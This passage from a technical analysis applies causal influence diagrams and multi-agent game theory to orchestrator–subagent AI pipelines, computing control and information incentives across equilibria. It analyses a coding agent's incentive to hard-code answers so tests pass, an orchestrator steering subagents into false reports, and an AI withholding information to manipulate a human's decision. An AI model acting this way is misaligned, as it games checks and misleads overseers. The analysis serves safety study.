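The factored merge meets all three conditions. The opening example in Carey and colleagues has the same graph layout. There, $X$ is a fair coin flip, and the outcome is 1 if the final decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If the agent can see the intermediate decision when it makes the final one, it can always score 1 by copying the coin's value into the first and then into the second. If it can't, its best possible average is 0.5. So the brief can have value, which the test for soluble diagrams could not establish.

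Their analysis also shows that a message's capacity can determine whether direct observation is useful. In another example, one decision combines two signals and passes on the answer, so the next decision doesn't need to see either signal. Direct observation becomes valuable again when they give the hidden answer more bits than the message can carry. An orchestrator is in a similar position when it decides whether to read a source as well as a subagent's summary. The source may be unnecessary if the summary can hold the whole answer, but it may be worth reading if the summary has a strict length limit.

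These results concern only the value of information. The complete graphical tests for the other three measures cover only single decisions, so in a factored merge we have to compute those measures from their definitions.

### Why improving one call at a time can miss the joint optimum

The coin example also explains why tuning each component separately can fail. The following calculation comes from the definitions and not from a published theorem. Let the brief be 0 or 1. Let $a$ be the probability that the orchestrator writes 1 when the claim is true minus the probability that it writes 1 when the claim is false. Let $b$ be the probability that the subagent reports "true" after a 1 minus the same probability after a 0. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false and utility is 1 for a correct report, then

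$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + ab).$$

If the subagent ignores the brief, $b$ is 0 and changing the brief makes no difference. If the orchestrator always writes the same brief, $a$ is 0 and changing how the subagent reads it doesn't help. When both are 0, the pipeline is right half the time and neither call can improve it alone, though changing both together could make it right every time.

The orchestrator and the subagent each have four deterministic rules, which makes 16 combinations. Two of them reach the optimum, one where 1 means "true" and one where 1 means "false". Four are stuck at one half. In the split model with equal rewards, those four are also Nash equilibria, so an equilibrium is not necessarily the best policy.

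Random variation can free a stuck pipeline. If it leads the subagent to react to the brief even slightly in one direction, the orchestrator gains by making the brief informative, and the subagent then gains by reacting more strongly. But if informative briefs are longer and the reward penalises length, the gain from a small reaction can be less than the penalty, and the orchestrator goes back to writing uninformative briefs. Penalties for cost are common in training, and E$^3$-Orch includes one.

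Published convergence results don't rule this out. Chen and colleagues prove that workers who improve one at a time reach an approximate equilibrium of their local game. They also bound how far the pipeline's overall utility can fall below the best total of the workers' local payoffs, but the bound loosens as the workers' outputs depend more on one another.

Changing one component can also break a pipeline that works. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, every report is correct. If an update to the subagent alone reverses its reading of the brief, $b$ becomes −1 and every report is wrong, although the new subagent would be correct every time with an orchestrator that used the opposite code. Wu and colleagues raise a related concern about training a main agent against frozen subagents and then using the updated model in both roles. The main agent has learned to work with the old subagents, which the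 updated model has replaced. Their method updates both roles from the same runs, which lets them adapt together but does not guarantee the joint optimum.

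## Computing the four measures for the whole and for each component

An analyst who has modelled a pipeline both as one agent and as several players can compute the four measures in each model and compare them. The definitions assume one agent in a fixed environment, so the merged model is easier. In the split model, the other players also make choices, so the analyst holds them to their equilibrium policies and treats them as part of the environment of the player under study.

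The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Solve the merged model, and compute the four measures for it.
2. Find the equilibria of the split model.
3. Pick one equilibrium and one player. Turn every other player's decision into a chance node that follows its equilibrium policy, and keep only the chosen player's utility nodes.
4. Apply the single-agent definitions to the model that remains.
5. Repeat for the other players, and then for every other equilibrium.
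6. Change the game itself, for example by adding an information link, and solve it again to see how all the players adapt.

Turning a partner's decision into a chance node is routine. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) explain in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that assigning policies to some decisions leaves a smaller game among the rest. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar method for a single agent with several decisions, in which the analyst assumes policies for the later decisions and studies the remaining one.

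For player $i$ in a model $\mathcal{M}$ whose partners follow $\pi^{-i}$, the best attainable payoff is

$$\mathcal{V}^i(\mathcal{M}, \pi^{-i}) = \max_{\hat\pi^i}\, \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[\mathcal{U}^i].$$

In equilibrium, $\mathcal{V}^i$ is what the player already gets. The fixed-partner value of observing $X$ is how much $\mathcal{V}^i$ rises when we add a link from $X$ to the player's decision. The fixed-partner value of controlling $X$ is how much $\mathcal{V}^i$ rises when the player also chooses the rule that sets $X$. Neither value can be negative, since the player can ignore a new observation or keep the old rule.

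For the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive, the analyst leaves the model unchanged and has to check *all* the player's best policies against those partners, not only the one in the equilibrium.

The re-solved value compares two games. If $\mathcal{M}'$ is the changed game, $\rho$ one of its equilibria and $\pi$ an equilibrium of the original, the value to player $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}^{\mathcal{M}'}_{\rho}[\mathcal{U}^i] - \mathbb{E}^{\mathcal{M}}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}^i].$$

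There may be several choices of $\rho$ and $\pi$, so the re-solved value is in general a set of numbers. Some of these numbers can be negative, because partners who know about a change may react to it.

Finding the equilibria usually takes the most computation. No fast algorithm is known even for approximating an equilibrium in which players randomise. The diagram reduces the work when it splits into parts that the analyst can solve separately. Hammond and colleagues timed this on a family of games in which one agent played alongside pairs playing matching pennies. Each pair formed its own subgame in the MAID, whereas the conventional game tree had no smaller parts. With nine agents, solving the MAID was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree. An orchestrator and a subagent whose best rules depend on each other must be solved together, but a large pipeline may contain groups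 that can be solved separately.

The open-source Python library PyCID finds all the deterministic equilibria of a MAID and, when there are two players, the randomised ones too. It also computes incentives in single-agent diagrams, so it covers much of the procedure.

### Changes the players know about and changes they don't

*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of a supply chain in which one firm's production is disrupted. The effect on the whole chain depends on whether the other firms know about the disruption and how they adapt. A causal question about a game must therefore specify which players can react.

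Hammond and colleagues make this precise by giving every node, not only decisions, the kind of extra parent that represents a decision rule in the relevance test. For a chance or utility node, the extra parent represents the node's probabilities. Arrows also run into each decision rule from the other rules it depends on. A *post-policy* intervention changes an ordinary node after the players have chosen their policies, so nobody adapts. Computing it means solving the game and then altering it. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a rule before the players choose, so its effects spread to the other players' policies. In this case, the game is altered first and then solved.

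A job market example illustrates the difference. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only the worker's education decides whether to hire them. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university reduces it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for turning a hard one away.

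If the worker is forced to go to university, their expected payoff depends on whether the firm knows. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old hiring rule, which in some equilibria rejects graduates because the firm expected nobody to have a degree. The worker's expected payoff is then between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. If the firm does know, a degree gives it no information about the worker, so it hires everyone, which earns it 0.5 on average, compared with −0.5 for rejecting everyone. The worker's expected payoff is then exactly 3.5.

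Re-solved values correspond to pre-policy interventions, which every player can react to. Fixed-partner values correspond to post-policy interventions for the partners, but not exactly for the player being measured, because the value of information and the value of control let that player choose a new policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers this mixture by letting each agent base its decisions on the interventions it can see. A fixed-partner value is then the value of a change that only the player being measured can see. The same paper proves that combinations of four primitive types of intervention can express any causal intervention in a game.

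Which value matters depends on how developers maintain the pipeline. If they give a subagent a new data source and retrain only that subagent, the orchestrator keeps its old policy, so the fixed-partner value applies. If they keep training both components together, the re-solved value is a better guide to how the pipeline will eventually behave.

### Why a failed graphical test still rules an incentive out

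The single-decision graphical tests remain sound for a player in a game if the player has one decision and its partners' policies are fixed. This follows from the definitions and does not require a published theorem about games.

Once the partners' decisions have become chance nodes, the player faces an ordinary single-decision diagram. In such a diagram, a failed test rules out the incentive for *every* choice of numbers, including those that a partner's equilibrium policy gives the partner's node. So if the test fails, we know without solving the game that the player lacks the incentive in every equilibrium, whatever the partners' rewards are. For example, if no directed path runs from a subagent's report through a log file to the subagent's reward, the subagent has no instrumental control incentive on the log file in any equilibrium.

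For the argument to hold, the paths must end at the player's own utility nodes, since an effect on another player's reward gives the player no incentive. The graph must show everything that each partner sees. The partners' random choices must also be independent of one another, because the tests assume independent noise.

This last condition fails if two of a partner's calls share a random seed. Hammond and colleagues build a game in which one agent uses a single coin flip to coordinate two decisions, and they represent the coin as a hidden common parent of both. This node opens a previously blocked path, which makes one player's rule relevant to another's. An analyst who left out the coin would trust a negative result that no longer holds. Drawing the shared seed as a node before running the tests avoids this error.

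Randomising partners cause a further difficulty for the two measures defined by counterfactuals. A policy such as "choose 1 with probability 0.4" gives the probabilities but not the function from noise to choices. Infinitely many functions fit, and they can give different answers about what the partner would have done in the same run if it had received a different message. Hammond and colleagues propose treating the partner's randomisation as independent across decision contexts when nothing more is known. The problem doesn't arise in a model with only deterministic policies.

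They also apply the single-decision tests to an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward but only the human knows what it is. They assume that all the actions before the robot's last one have been taken, which leaves a single decision. The human's preferences affect the human's action, which the robot sees, so the graph admits a response incentive on the preferences. The robot's action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the graph also admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. The graph shows only that these incentives are possible. For example, there would be no response incentive on the preferences if the human acted the same way whatever their preferences were.

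### Why a successful test promises less in a game

In the single-agent completeness proofs, we can choose the numbers on the graph freely, and we typically make each variable on a path copy the one before. In a game, some of the variables on the path may be partners' decisions. We can choose the partners' utilities, but their policies must then be equilibrium policies under those utilities, so we can assume that a partner copies a message only if copying is part of an equilibrium.

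If we can choose each player's utility separately, we can recover part of the result by giving every partner a constant payoff. Every policy is then a best response for the partners, including those used in the single-agent proof. So if a test succeeds for a one-decision player, the incentive is present in *some* equilibrium of *some* game on that graph.

This is weak, because nobody is trying to model partners who don't care what happens. Making a partner's reward constant also doesn't work if the players share a reward, since it becomes constant for all of them. A successful test doesn't show that the incentive is present in every equilibrium. If we already know what the components are rewarded for, it doesn't even show that the incentive is present in any equilibrium. In Case D below, the test succeeds but no equilibrium has the incentive.

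### The state of multi-agent theory

Researchers have planned to extend these tests to games since at least 2019. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an early version of the work, had the subtitle "Single Action Settings" and promised a second part on multiple actions and agents. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues wrote that one purpose of their work on equilibria was to extend the analysis of incentives to several agents.

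In 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* still listed the analysis of incentives in multi-agent systems as the priority for further research, and warned that the extension is "by no means trivial". One reason is that information can have negative value in a game if other agents know who has gained it. Another is that an analyst has to decide whether an incentive should hold under some equilibria or all of them.

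Later work has filled in other parts of the theory, including the 2024 account of interventions and Fox's treatment of players with imperfect memory. A complete set of graphical tests for the four measures in games does not seem to have appeared, though the literature is scattered and some of it is much older. For example, Wang's 2007 engineering thesis, *Graphical Modeling of Asymmetric Games and Value of Information*, studied the value of information in multi-agent decision systems.

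*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) reviews the combination of causal models with game theory and concludes that practical uses remain limited despite the theoretical advances, partly because the models are hard to understand and implement. For now, anyone who wants the four measures for a pipeline has to compute them case by case.

### The example as one agent

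The example pipeline is small enough that the four measures can be computed by hand. As before, the orchestrator sees the claim's truth $X$ and the subagent sees only the brief $M$. The brief and the report $Y$ can each be 0 or 1, and the claim is true ($X=1$) with probability 0.3. All results for this example are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published analysis.

In case A, the pipeline is a single agent that earns 1 if the report is correct ($Y=X$) and 0 otherwise. In the pooled merge, the agent sees $X$ and sets $Y$ equal to it, so it always earns 1. If it couldn't see $X$, it would do best to always report "false", which is correct with probability 0.7. Observing $X$ is therefore worth $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. Every optimal policy changes the report when $X$ changes, so there is a response incentive on $X$.

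The factored merge reaches the same value, since the brief can convey the truth. We can't measure an orchestrator's incentive to control $Y$ in either merged model, because $Y$ is one of the merged agent's own decisions and the control measures apply only to variables that aren't. We can examine whether the orchestrator steers the subagent only if we use the split model.

### Two equilibria with the same rewards

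Now let the orchestrator and the subagent be separate players that each earn 1 when the report is correct. To find all the equilibria, let $q_1$ be the probability that the subagent reports "true" when the brief is 1, and $q_0$ the probability that it reports "true" when the brief is 0.

If $q_1 > q_0$, the orchestrator does best to write 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false. The subagent then does best to copy the brief, so both players earn 1. This is case B. If $q_0 > q_1$, the same thing happens with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped.

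The remaining possibility is that $q_1 = q_0 = q$, so the brief has no effect on the report. Both players then earn

$$0.3q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q.$$

The subagent can get 0.7 by reporting "false" every time, so $q$ must be 0 in equilibrium, which is case C. In its simplest form, the orchestrator always writes 0 and the subagent reports "false" whatever the brief says. As in the earlier example with an evenly likely claim, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

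The orchestrator may also write briefs that are slightly informative in case C, as long as neither brief makes the claim more likely to be true than false. The subagent still does best by reporting "false". So the game has many equilibria, but each gives both players a payoff of either 1 or 0.7.

### Different rewards

In case D, the subagent still earns 1 for a correct report, but the orchestrator earns 1 whenever the subagent reports "true". A developer could create this situation by rewarding an orchestrator for the number of claims its pipeline confirms.

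The brief doesn't affect the report in any equilibrium of this game. Suppose it did, with $q_1 > q_0$. The orchestrator would earn more by writing 1 than by writing 0 whether or not the claim was true, so it would always write 1. The brief would then carry no information, and the subagent would do best to report "false", because the claim is true with probability 0.3. That makes $q_1$ equal to 0, which contradicts $q_1 > q_0$. Swapping the two briefs gives the same contradiction.

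So $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal, and as before, the subagent does best by setting both to 0. In every equilibrium it always reports "false", which gives the orchestrator 0 and the subagent 0.7. The orchestrator could state the truth in the brief, but the subagent has no reason to believe it, because the orchestrator would write the same brief whatever the truth was.

### The measures in each case

The table gives the fixed-partner measures for the three split cases. All three have the same graph, and B and C also have the same rewards.

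| | B: shared reward, informative brief | C: shared reward, ignored brief | D: different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's payoff | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Subagent's payoff | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Orchestrator's value of control over $Y$ | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Orchestrator's instrumental control incentive on $Y$ | yes | no | no |
| Subagent's value of observing $X$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Subagent's response incentive on $X$ | yes | no | no |

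We compute the orchestrator's value of control by letting it choose the subagent's rule as well as its own. In B it already earns the maximum of 1, so control adds nothing. In C it could write the truth into the brief and make the subagent copy it, which raises the payoff from 0.7 to 1. This depends on the new rule being able to use the brief. If the orchestrator could only fix the report at a constant, it would still choose "false" and gain nothing. In D a constant is enough, because making every report "true" raises the orchestrator's payoff from 0 to 1.

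For the instrumental control incentive, we keep the subagent's rule and work out what the utility would be if a different brief affected it through the report. In B, suppose the claim is true. The orchestrator's only optimal brief is 1, which leads to a correct report and a payoff of 1. With a brief of 0, the report would have been "false" and the payoff 0. Because the payoffs differ, the incentive is present. In C and D, the subagent reports "false" after either brief, so changing the brief has no effect and there is no incentive. The two control measures give opposite results in all three cases because only one of them depends on what the orchestrator can influence.

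The value to the subagent of observing $X$ depends on what the orchestrator already passes on. In B, the brief contains the truth, so direct access adds nothing. In C and D, the subagent earns 0.7 without access to $X$ and could earn 1 with it, a gain of 0.3.

The response incentive on $X$ follows a different pattern. In B, the subagent's only optimal policy is to copy the brief. Intervening to change $X$ changes the brief and therefore the report, so the subagent responds to $X$ even though it never sees $X$. In C and D, always reporting "false" is an optimal policy that responds to nothing, so there is no response incentive.

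Observing $X$ was worth 0.3 to the merged agent. In the split model, we can also calculate what the orchestrator would lose if it could no longer see $X$. In B, its best brief would be a constant 0, and its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.7. In C and D it would lose nothing, because nothing acts on its briefs. So in B the orchestrator's observation accounts for the whole 0.3, while in C the subagent would gain 0.3 if it could observe $X$. The merged model alone shows that the information is valuable to the pipeline, but not which component's access to it matters.

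### Solving the game again

The last step is to change the game and let both players adapt. Suppose the developers give the subagent access to $X$ and everybody knows it. The subagent then does best to report the truth whatever the brief says, so it earns 1 in every equilibrium. Its re-solved gain is 0 starting from B and 0.3 starting from C or D. These equal the fixed-partner values, because the orchestrator's actions cannot affect the subagent's payoff once the subagent sees $X$. Starting from D, the orchestrator's payoff also rises from 0 to 0.3, because the report is now "true" whenever the claim is true.

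The two kinds of value differ if the developers change the orchestrator's rule instead. Suppose that in case D they force it to write honest briefs, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the subagent keeps its old policy, it still reports "false", and the payoffs stay at 0 for the orchestrator and 0.7 for the subagent. If the subagent can adapt, it starts to copy the brief, which raises the orchestrator's payoff to 0.3 and the subagent's to 1.

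Honesty therefore appears to gain the orchestrator nothing when the subagent is held fixed, but it gains 0.3 when the game is solved again. The orchestrator still can't secure this gain by itself, because once the subagent trusted the briefs, the orchestrator could earn 1 by writing 1 every time, and the subagent would then have reason to stop trusting them. The developers' intervention works because it removes the option of always writing 1.

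### In some equilibrium or in every equilibrium

Cases B and C show that the graph and the rewards together may not determine a component's incentives. In the shared-reward game, the subagent has a response incentive on $X$ in one equilibrium but not in another. Anyone reporting on a pipeline therefore has to specify whether an incentive is present in *some* equilibrium or in *every* equilibrium. The orchestrator has an instrumental control incentive on $Y$ in some equilibria of the shared-reward game, but in no equilibrium of case D.

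Hammond and colleagues treat the answer to a causal question about a game as a set, with one entry for each equilibrium. An analyst can check whether a claim holds for some or all entries, report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and take an average. Their study of the UK home insurance market shows how much the choice among these methods can matter.

In their model, two firms set prices for a customer who is already with one of them, and 28% of customers never switch. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, had proposed a ban on charging new and existing customers different prices. In the diagram, the ban deletes the links through which each firm learns which company the customer is with. The firms know about the ban before they set their prices, so this is a pre-policy intervention and the results are re-solved values.

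The model considers only deterministic equilibria that survive small mistakes by the players. The average customer is better off by £52 in every such equilibrium before the ban, and by about £23 in every one after it. In the model, the ban therefore hurts customers whichever equilibrium the market is in, though this conclusion relies on what Hammond and colleagues call a highly simplified model.

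The ban's effect on switching is less certain. Before the ban, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch, depending on the equilibrium. Afterwards, 0% or 43.2% do. If each equilibrium is given equal weight, the average falls from 36% to 21.6%. Hammond and colleagues take this as confirming the regulator's prediction that fewer people would switch. But switching would rise if the market moved from the 0% equilibrium to the 43.2% one. The average shows little about the ban's effect unless there is some reason to think the equilibria are equally likely.

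The usual refinements of Nash equilibrium don't exclude case C. Subgame perfection has no effect because the game has no smaller part to solve separately. Case C also satisfies trembling-hand perfection, which requires each policy to remain a best response when the other player occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose the orchestrator sometimes writes 1 by accident, whether or not the claim is true. The claim is still true with probability 0.3 after a brief of 1, so the subagent still does best to report "false". If the subagent's own mistakes are equally common after either brief, the orchestrator has no reason to prefer one brief to the other.

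Training one call at a time can leave a pipeline stuck in case C, even though both players would be better off in case B and an analyst might choose it for that reason. To know which column of the table applies to a particular pipeline, we need to know its components' policies as well as their rewards.

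## When an orchestrator gains an incentive to control a subagent's or tool's output

In case B of the example pipeline, both players earn 1 for a correct report and the subagent follows the brief. The orchestrator has an instrumental control incentive on the report. The merged models describe the same software but cannot represent this incentive, because the analyst draws the boundary of the orchestrator's decision in a different place.

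In the pooled merge, one decision sets the brief $M$ and the report $Y$ together. The report is part of what the agent chooses, so no separate variable lies between the choice and the utility. In the split model, the orchestrator chooses only the brief. The subagent's decision becomes a chance node once we hold its policy fixed, and it lies on a directed path to the orchestrator's utility:

$$M \to Y \to U^O.$$

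The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive checks for this kind of path, so the split graph admits the incentive on the report. The test doesn't depend on the subagent's reward and gives the same result whether the two players want the same thing or opposite things, so the new incentive isn't evidence of a conflict.

The factored merge shows that the path doesn't need a second reward either. That model treats the brief and the report as two decisions of one agent. If we fix the agent's rule for the report and study only the brief, the report again becomes a chance node between the brief and utility. The agent then has an incentive to control its own later step, which is just planning, like writing a shopping list to guide what you buy later. But a merged agent can also change its rule for the report, while a separate orchestrator has to work with whatever rule the subagent has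 adopted.

### Tools and frozen subagents

A tool follows a fixed rule, so its output is normally a chance node whether the analyst models the pipeline as one agent or several. If the orchestrator's query affects the output and the output affects the orchestrator's utility, the graph admits an incentive to control the output in both models.

Suppose a coding agent submits a program to a test suite and earns 1 if the program passes. A general solution passes with probability 0.9, and a program that hard-codes the expected answers always passes, so hard-coding is the agent's only optimal choice. If the agent hard-coded the answers but the test result were the one a general solution would have produced, its expected payoff would be 0.9 instead of 1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the test result. Modelling other components as separate players doesn't change this,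 provided they don't affect the tests.

The incentive disappears only if the analyst merges the tool into the decision, using one node for both the program and its test result. This is usually a mistake, because it lets the modelled agent choose a pass for any program, which the real agent can't do, and it hides the reason for hard-coding. The analyst could allow only the pairs of program and result that the test suite would produce, but this doesn't work if the results are partly random.

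A frozen subagent that never adapts to how its reports are used counts as a tool here. Modelling it and an orchestrator that is still training as a single player causes the same error, because the reports then appear in the diagram as something training can choose directly, when it can only influence them through the orchestrator's briefs.

### What full control would be worth

To find the orchestrator's value of control over the report, we let the orchestrator choose both its own rule and the subagent's. Everitt and colleagues require the subagent's rule to respect the graph, so a controlled report can depend on the brief but not directly on the claim's truth, $X$.

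Finding the best rule for the brief together with the best rule from brief to report is also the problem that the factored merge solves. Let $\mathcal{V}^O_{\text{fact}}$ be the best value of the factored merge on the orchestrator's objective, and let $\pi$ be an equilibrium of the split model. Then

$$\text{VoC}^O(Y) = \mathcal{V}^O_{\text{fact}} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U^O].$$

This identity follows from the definitions and isn't a published theorem. It assumes the report is the subagent's only decision. The merge covers only the orchestrator and this subagent, and any other players in the pipeline keep their equilibrium policies throughout. The identity reproduces the earlier results, $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ for case C, where the subagent ignores the brief despite the shared reward, and $1 - 0 = 1$ for case D, where the orchestrator earns 1 for every report of "true".

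The factored merge can itself fall short of the pooled merge, in which the report can depend directly on $X$. Adding this shortfall gives the whole cost of separation to the orchestrator:

$$\mathcal{V}^O_{\text{pool}} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U^O] = \underbrace{\mathcal{V}^O_{\text{pool}} - \mathcal{V}^O_{\text{fact}}}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{V}^O_{\text{fact}} - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U^O]}_{\text{value of control}}.$$

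Suppose the players share a reward for correct reports and the claim is true with probability 0.3, as before, but the subagent misreads the brief 10% of the time, taking a 1 for a 0 or a 0 for a 1. The pooled merge still earns 1. The factored merge does best to write the truth into the brief and report whatever it reads, which is right 90% of the time. If the actual subagent is stuck in the equilibrium where it ignores the brief and always reports "false", both players earn 0.7. So the total cost is

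$$1 - 0.7 = \underbrace{(1 - 0.9)}_{0.1} + \underbrace{(0.9 - 0.7)}_{0.2}.$$

The value of control is 0.2 rather than 0.3 because choosing the subagent's rule doesn't stop it from misreading the brief. What the subagent reads is a separate node between the brief and the report. Its value of control is 0 while the subagent ignores what it reads and 0.1 once the subagent follows the brief. An engineer who repaired the message format before changing the subagent's rule would therefore see no benefit and might wrongly undo the repair.

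Part of the value of control may come from conflicting rewards and part from poor coordination. We can separate the two using the orchestrator's payoff in its best equilibrium. The loss from conflict is the gap between the orchestrator's payoff under the factored merge and its payoff in the best equilibrium. This loss remains however well the players coordinate. The loss from poor coordination is the gap between the orchestrator's payoffs in the best equilibrium and the actual one. If the players have equal rewards, conflict causes no loss, because the best joint policy is itself an equilibrium.

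| | Pooled value | Actual payoff | Information loss | Conflict | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief misread 10% of the time, ignored | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Brief misread 10% of the time, followed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case C | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Case D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These are all disadvantages for the orchestrator, but a developer may want some of them to stay large. In case D, the subagent ignores the brief, so 70% of its reports are right. If the orchestrator had full control, it would set every report to "true", and 70% would be wrong.

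### Working influence and unmet gains

In Case B, the orchestrator has an instrumental control incentive but the value of control is zero, as in ordinary delegation. The orchestrator writes an accurate brief because the report depends on it, and the subagent already reports what the orchestrator would have chosen. Removing the incentive would mean making the report independent of the brief, which would leave the subagent to guess.

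Case D is the reverse: the value of control is 1, but the orchestrator has no working influence. Such a pipeline can look safe in testing, but could stop looking safe if a developer swapped in a subagent that trusted the orchestrator's briefs. The orchestrator could then write 1 every time and earn 1.

A zero value of control can also mean that the steering has already succeeded. Suppose 30% of claims are sound, 20% are doubtful and 50% are false. The subagent sees only the brief and accepts or rejects the claim. It earns 1 for accepting a sound claim or rejecting a doubtful or false one. The orchestrator sees which kind of claim it is and earns 1 if the subagent accepts a sound or doubtful claim or rejects a false one.

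In one equilibrium, the orchestrator writes 1 for both sound and doubtful claims and 0 for false ones. After a 1, the claim is sound with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, so the subagent's best response is to accept. The orchestrator earns 1, the most it could get, so it has a control incentive on the report and a value of control of zero, as in case B. But the subagent earns only 0.8, because it accepts every doubtful claim. It would gain 0.2 by seeing the claim for itself, whereas in case B it would gain nothing.

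This influence lasts only while doubtful claims are no more common than sound ones. If 40% of claims were doubtful, 30% false and 30% sound, a claim with a brief of 1 would be sound only three times in seven, so the subagent would do better to reject it. The brief then has no effect in any equilibrium. The subagent rejects everything, the orchestrator earns 0.3, and its value of control rises to 0.7. A change in the mix of claims can therefore end the orchestrator's influence even if the graph and the rewards stay the same.

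### Four reasoning patterns

The path $M \to Y \to U^O$ shows that the brief could matter to the orchestrator through the report, but not why the subagent would react to the brief. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) finds that an agent in a MAID can have only four kinds of reason to care about its decision, each with its own arrangement of paths. The result holds when players use well-distinguishing strategies, in which every distinction a player makes has an effect. The paper also proves a converse, that if one of the four arrangements is present, some choice of numbers on the graph makes the agent care.

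*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives a procedure for finding the patterns in a graph. In the simplified versions below, player $A$ makes decision $D^A$ and player $B$ makes decision $D^B$. An arrow can stand for a longer chain.

| Pattern | Paths | Pipeline example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | $D^A \to U^A$, without passing through another player's decision | The orchestrator pays for every call it makes |
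| Manipulation | $D^A \to D^B \to U^A$ and $D^A \to U^B$ | The orchestrator writes the instructions that the subagent earns its reward for following |
| Signalling | $D^A \to D^B \to U^A$ and $D^A \leftarrow X \to U^B$ | The orchestrator knows whether a claim is true and briefs a subagent that doesn't |
| Revealing-denying | $D^A \to F \leftarrow X \to U^B$ and $F \to D^B \to U^A$ | The orchestrator decides whether the subagent gets a source document |

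Manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying all need a second player. Each contains a path from $A$'s decision through $B$'s decision to $A$'s utility, so each passes the graphical test for a control incentive on $B$'s decision. Each also contains a path that gives $B$ a reason to react to $A$'s decision. In signalling, the variable $X$ that $A$ signals about must also matter to $A$.

Merging the players therefore changes the pattern. The brief is a signal in the split model of the example pipeline, but it has a direct effect in the factored merge, where only the agent's own later decision comes between the brief and utility. Antos and Pfeffer's search procedure is stricter than their verbal description. It counts an effect as direct only if there is no decision on the path, so it would not count the brief's effect in the factored merge as direct.

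Manipulation can give an orchestrator the influence it lacks in case D. The orchestrator still earns 1 for each report of "true", but the subagent now earns 1 for matching the brief instead of the truth. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the orchestrator always writes 1 and the subagent always reports "true". The orchestrator's value of control falls from 1 to 0, and it gains an effective control incentive. Rewarding the subagent for obedience raises the share of wrong reports from 30% to 70%.

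With revealing-denying, a player can influence another through information it doesn't have itself. Suppose the orchestrator hasn't read the source document that would settle the claim, but can attach it to the brief. The orchestrator still earns 1 for each report of "true", and the subagent again earns 1 for accuracy. If the claim is true with probability 0.3, a subagent without the document always reports "false", and one with the document reports "true" 30% of the time, so the orchestrator attaches it. If the claim is true with probability 0.6, a subagent without the document always reports "true", so the orchestrator withholds it and earns 1 instead of 0.6.

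*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a more alarming case with the same structure. An AI in a nuclear command system is trained to prevent launches, and it controls whether a human receives an intelligence report that the AI itself hasn't seen. The human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. The AI reveals the report if an attack is more likely than not, because the human would otherwise launch, and withholds it if an attack is less likely than not, because the human would not launch if they didn't see it.

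The patterns can also help narrow down which components might be distorting information. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, consider an intelligence agency whose members collect information, summarise it and pass it up to superiors, much as subagents do. Either none or exactly two of the members are secretly working against the agency. Members whose decisions show manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying are more suspect than the rest, and the paths show which variable each of them might falsify. An investigator can work this out without knowing the exact payoffs. However, the patterns show only who would have a reason to misreport if they were disloyal, and an honest summariser in a well-run pipeline also signals.

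### Removing inputs that a partner has no reason to use

The control test follows every directed path, including those through information a partner has no reason to use. It therefore makes sense to delete the information links into each partner's decision that are nonrequisite given that partner's own utility before tracing control paths.

Suppose the subagent can see directly whether the claim is true, and its payoff depends only on the truth and its report. The brief then has no value to the subagent, as in the earlier diagram where the subagent saw $X$, so the link $M \to Y$ is nonrequisite. Deleting that link removes the orchestrator's path to its own utility. The original graph admits a control incentive on the report, but the pruned graph does not. A bonus for following the brief's instructions would add an arrow $M \to U^S$, which makes the link $M \to Y$ requisite again and restores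 the control path.

We judge the partner's inputs by the partner's utility because the partner decides whether to use them. A priority tag in the brief might matter a great deal to the orchestrator's utility, but if it carries no information about the subagent's own payoff, the subagent has no reason to act on it. Pruning the orchestrator's observations does not affect this test, because the path starts at the orchestrator's decision.

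*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) combines this pruning with the search for reasoning patterns. If a decision shows none of the four patterns, the algorithm deletes the decision's inputs and replaces it with a chance node that picks each option with equal probability. It then prunes and searches again until nothing changes. The running time is polynomial in the size of the graph, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

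Deleting one link can remove influence elsewhere in the pipeline. Suppose a planner sends a note to the orchestrator to change the brief and, through it, the report. Deleting the link from the brief to the report also stops the note from affecting the report. If the planner has no other way to affect its utility, it has no reason to prefer one note to another.

A negative result after pruning is less certain than one on the original graph. A partner that is indifferent between two actions might choose between them based on an irrelevant message, so pruning can remove equilibria. The pruned result therefore applies only to players that ignore irrelevant inputs. If the original graph has no control path, no partner's behaviour can create one.

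### The subagent's incentive to control the verdict

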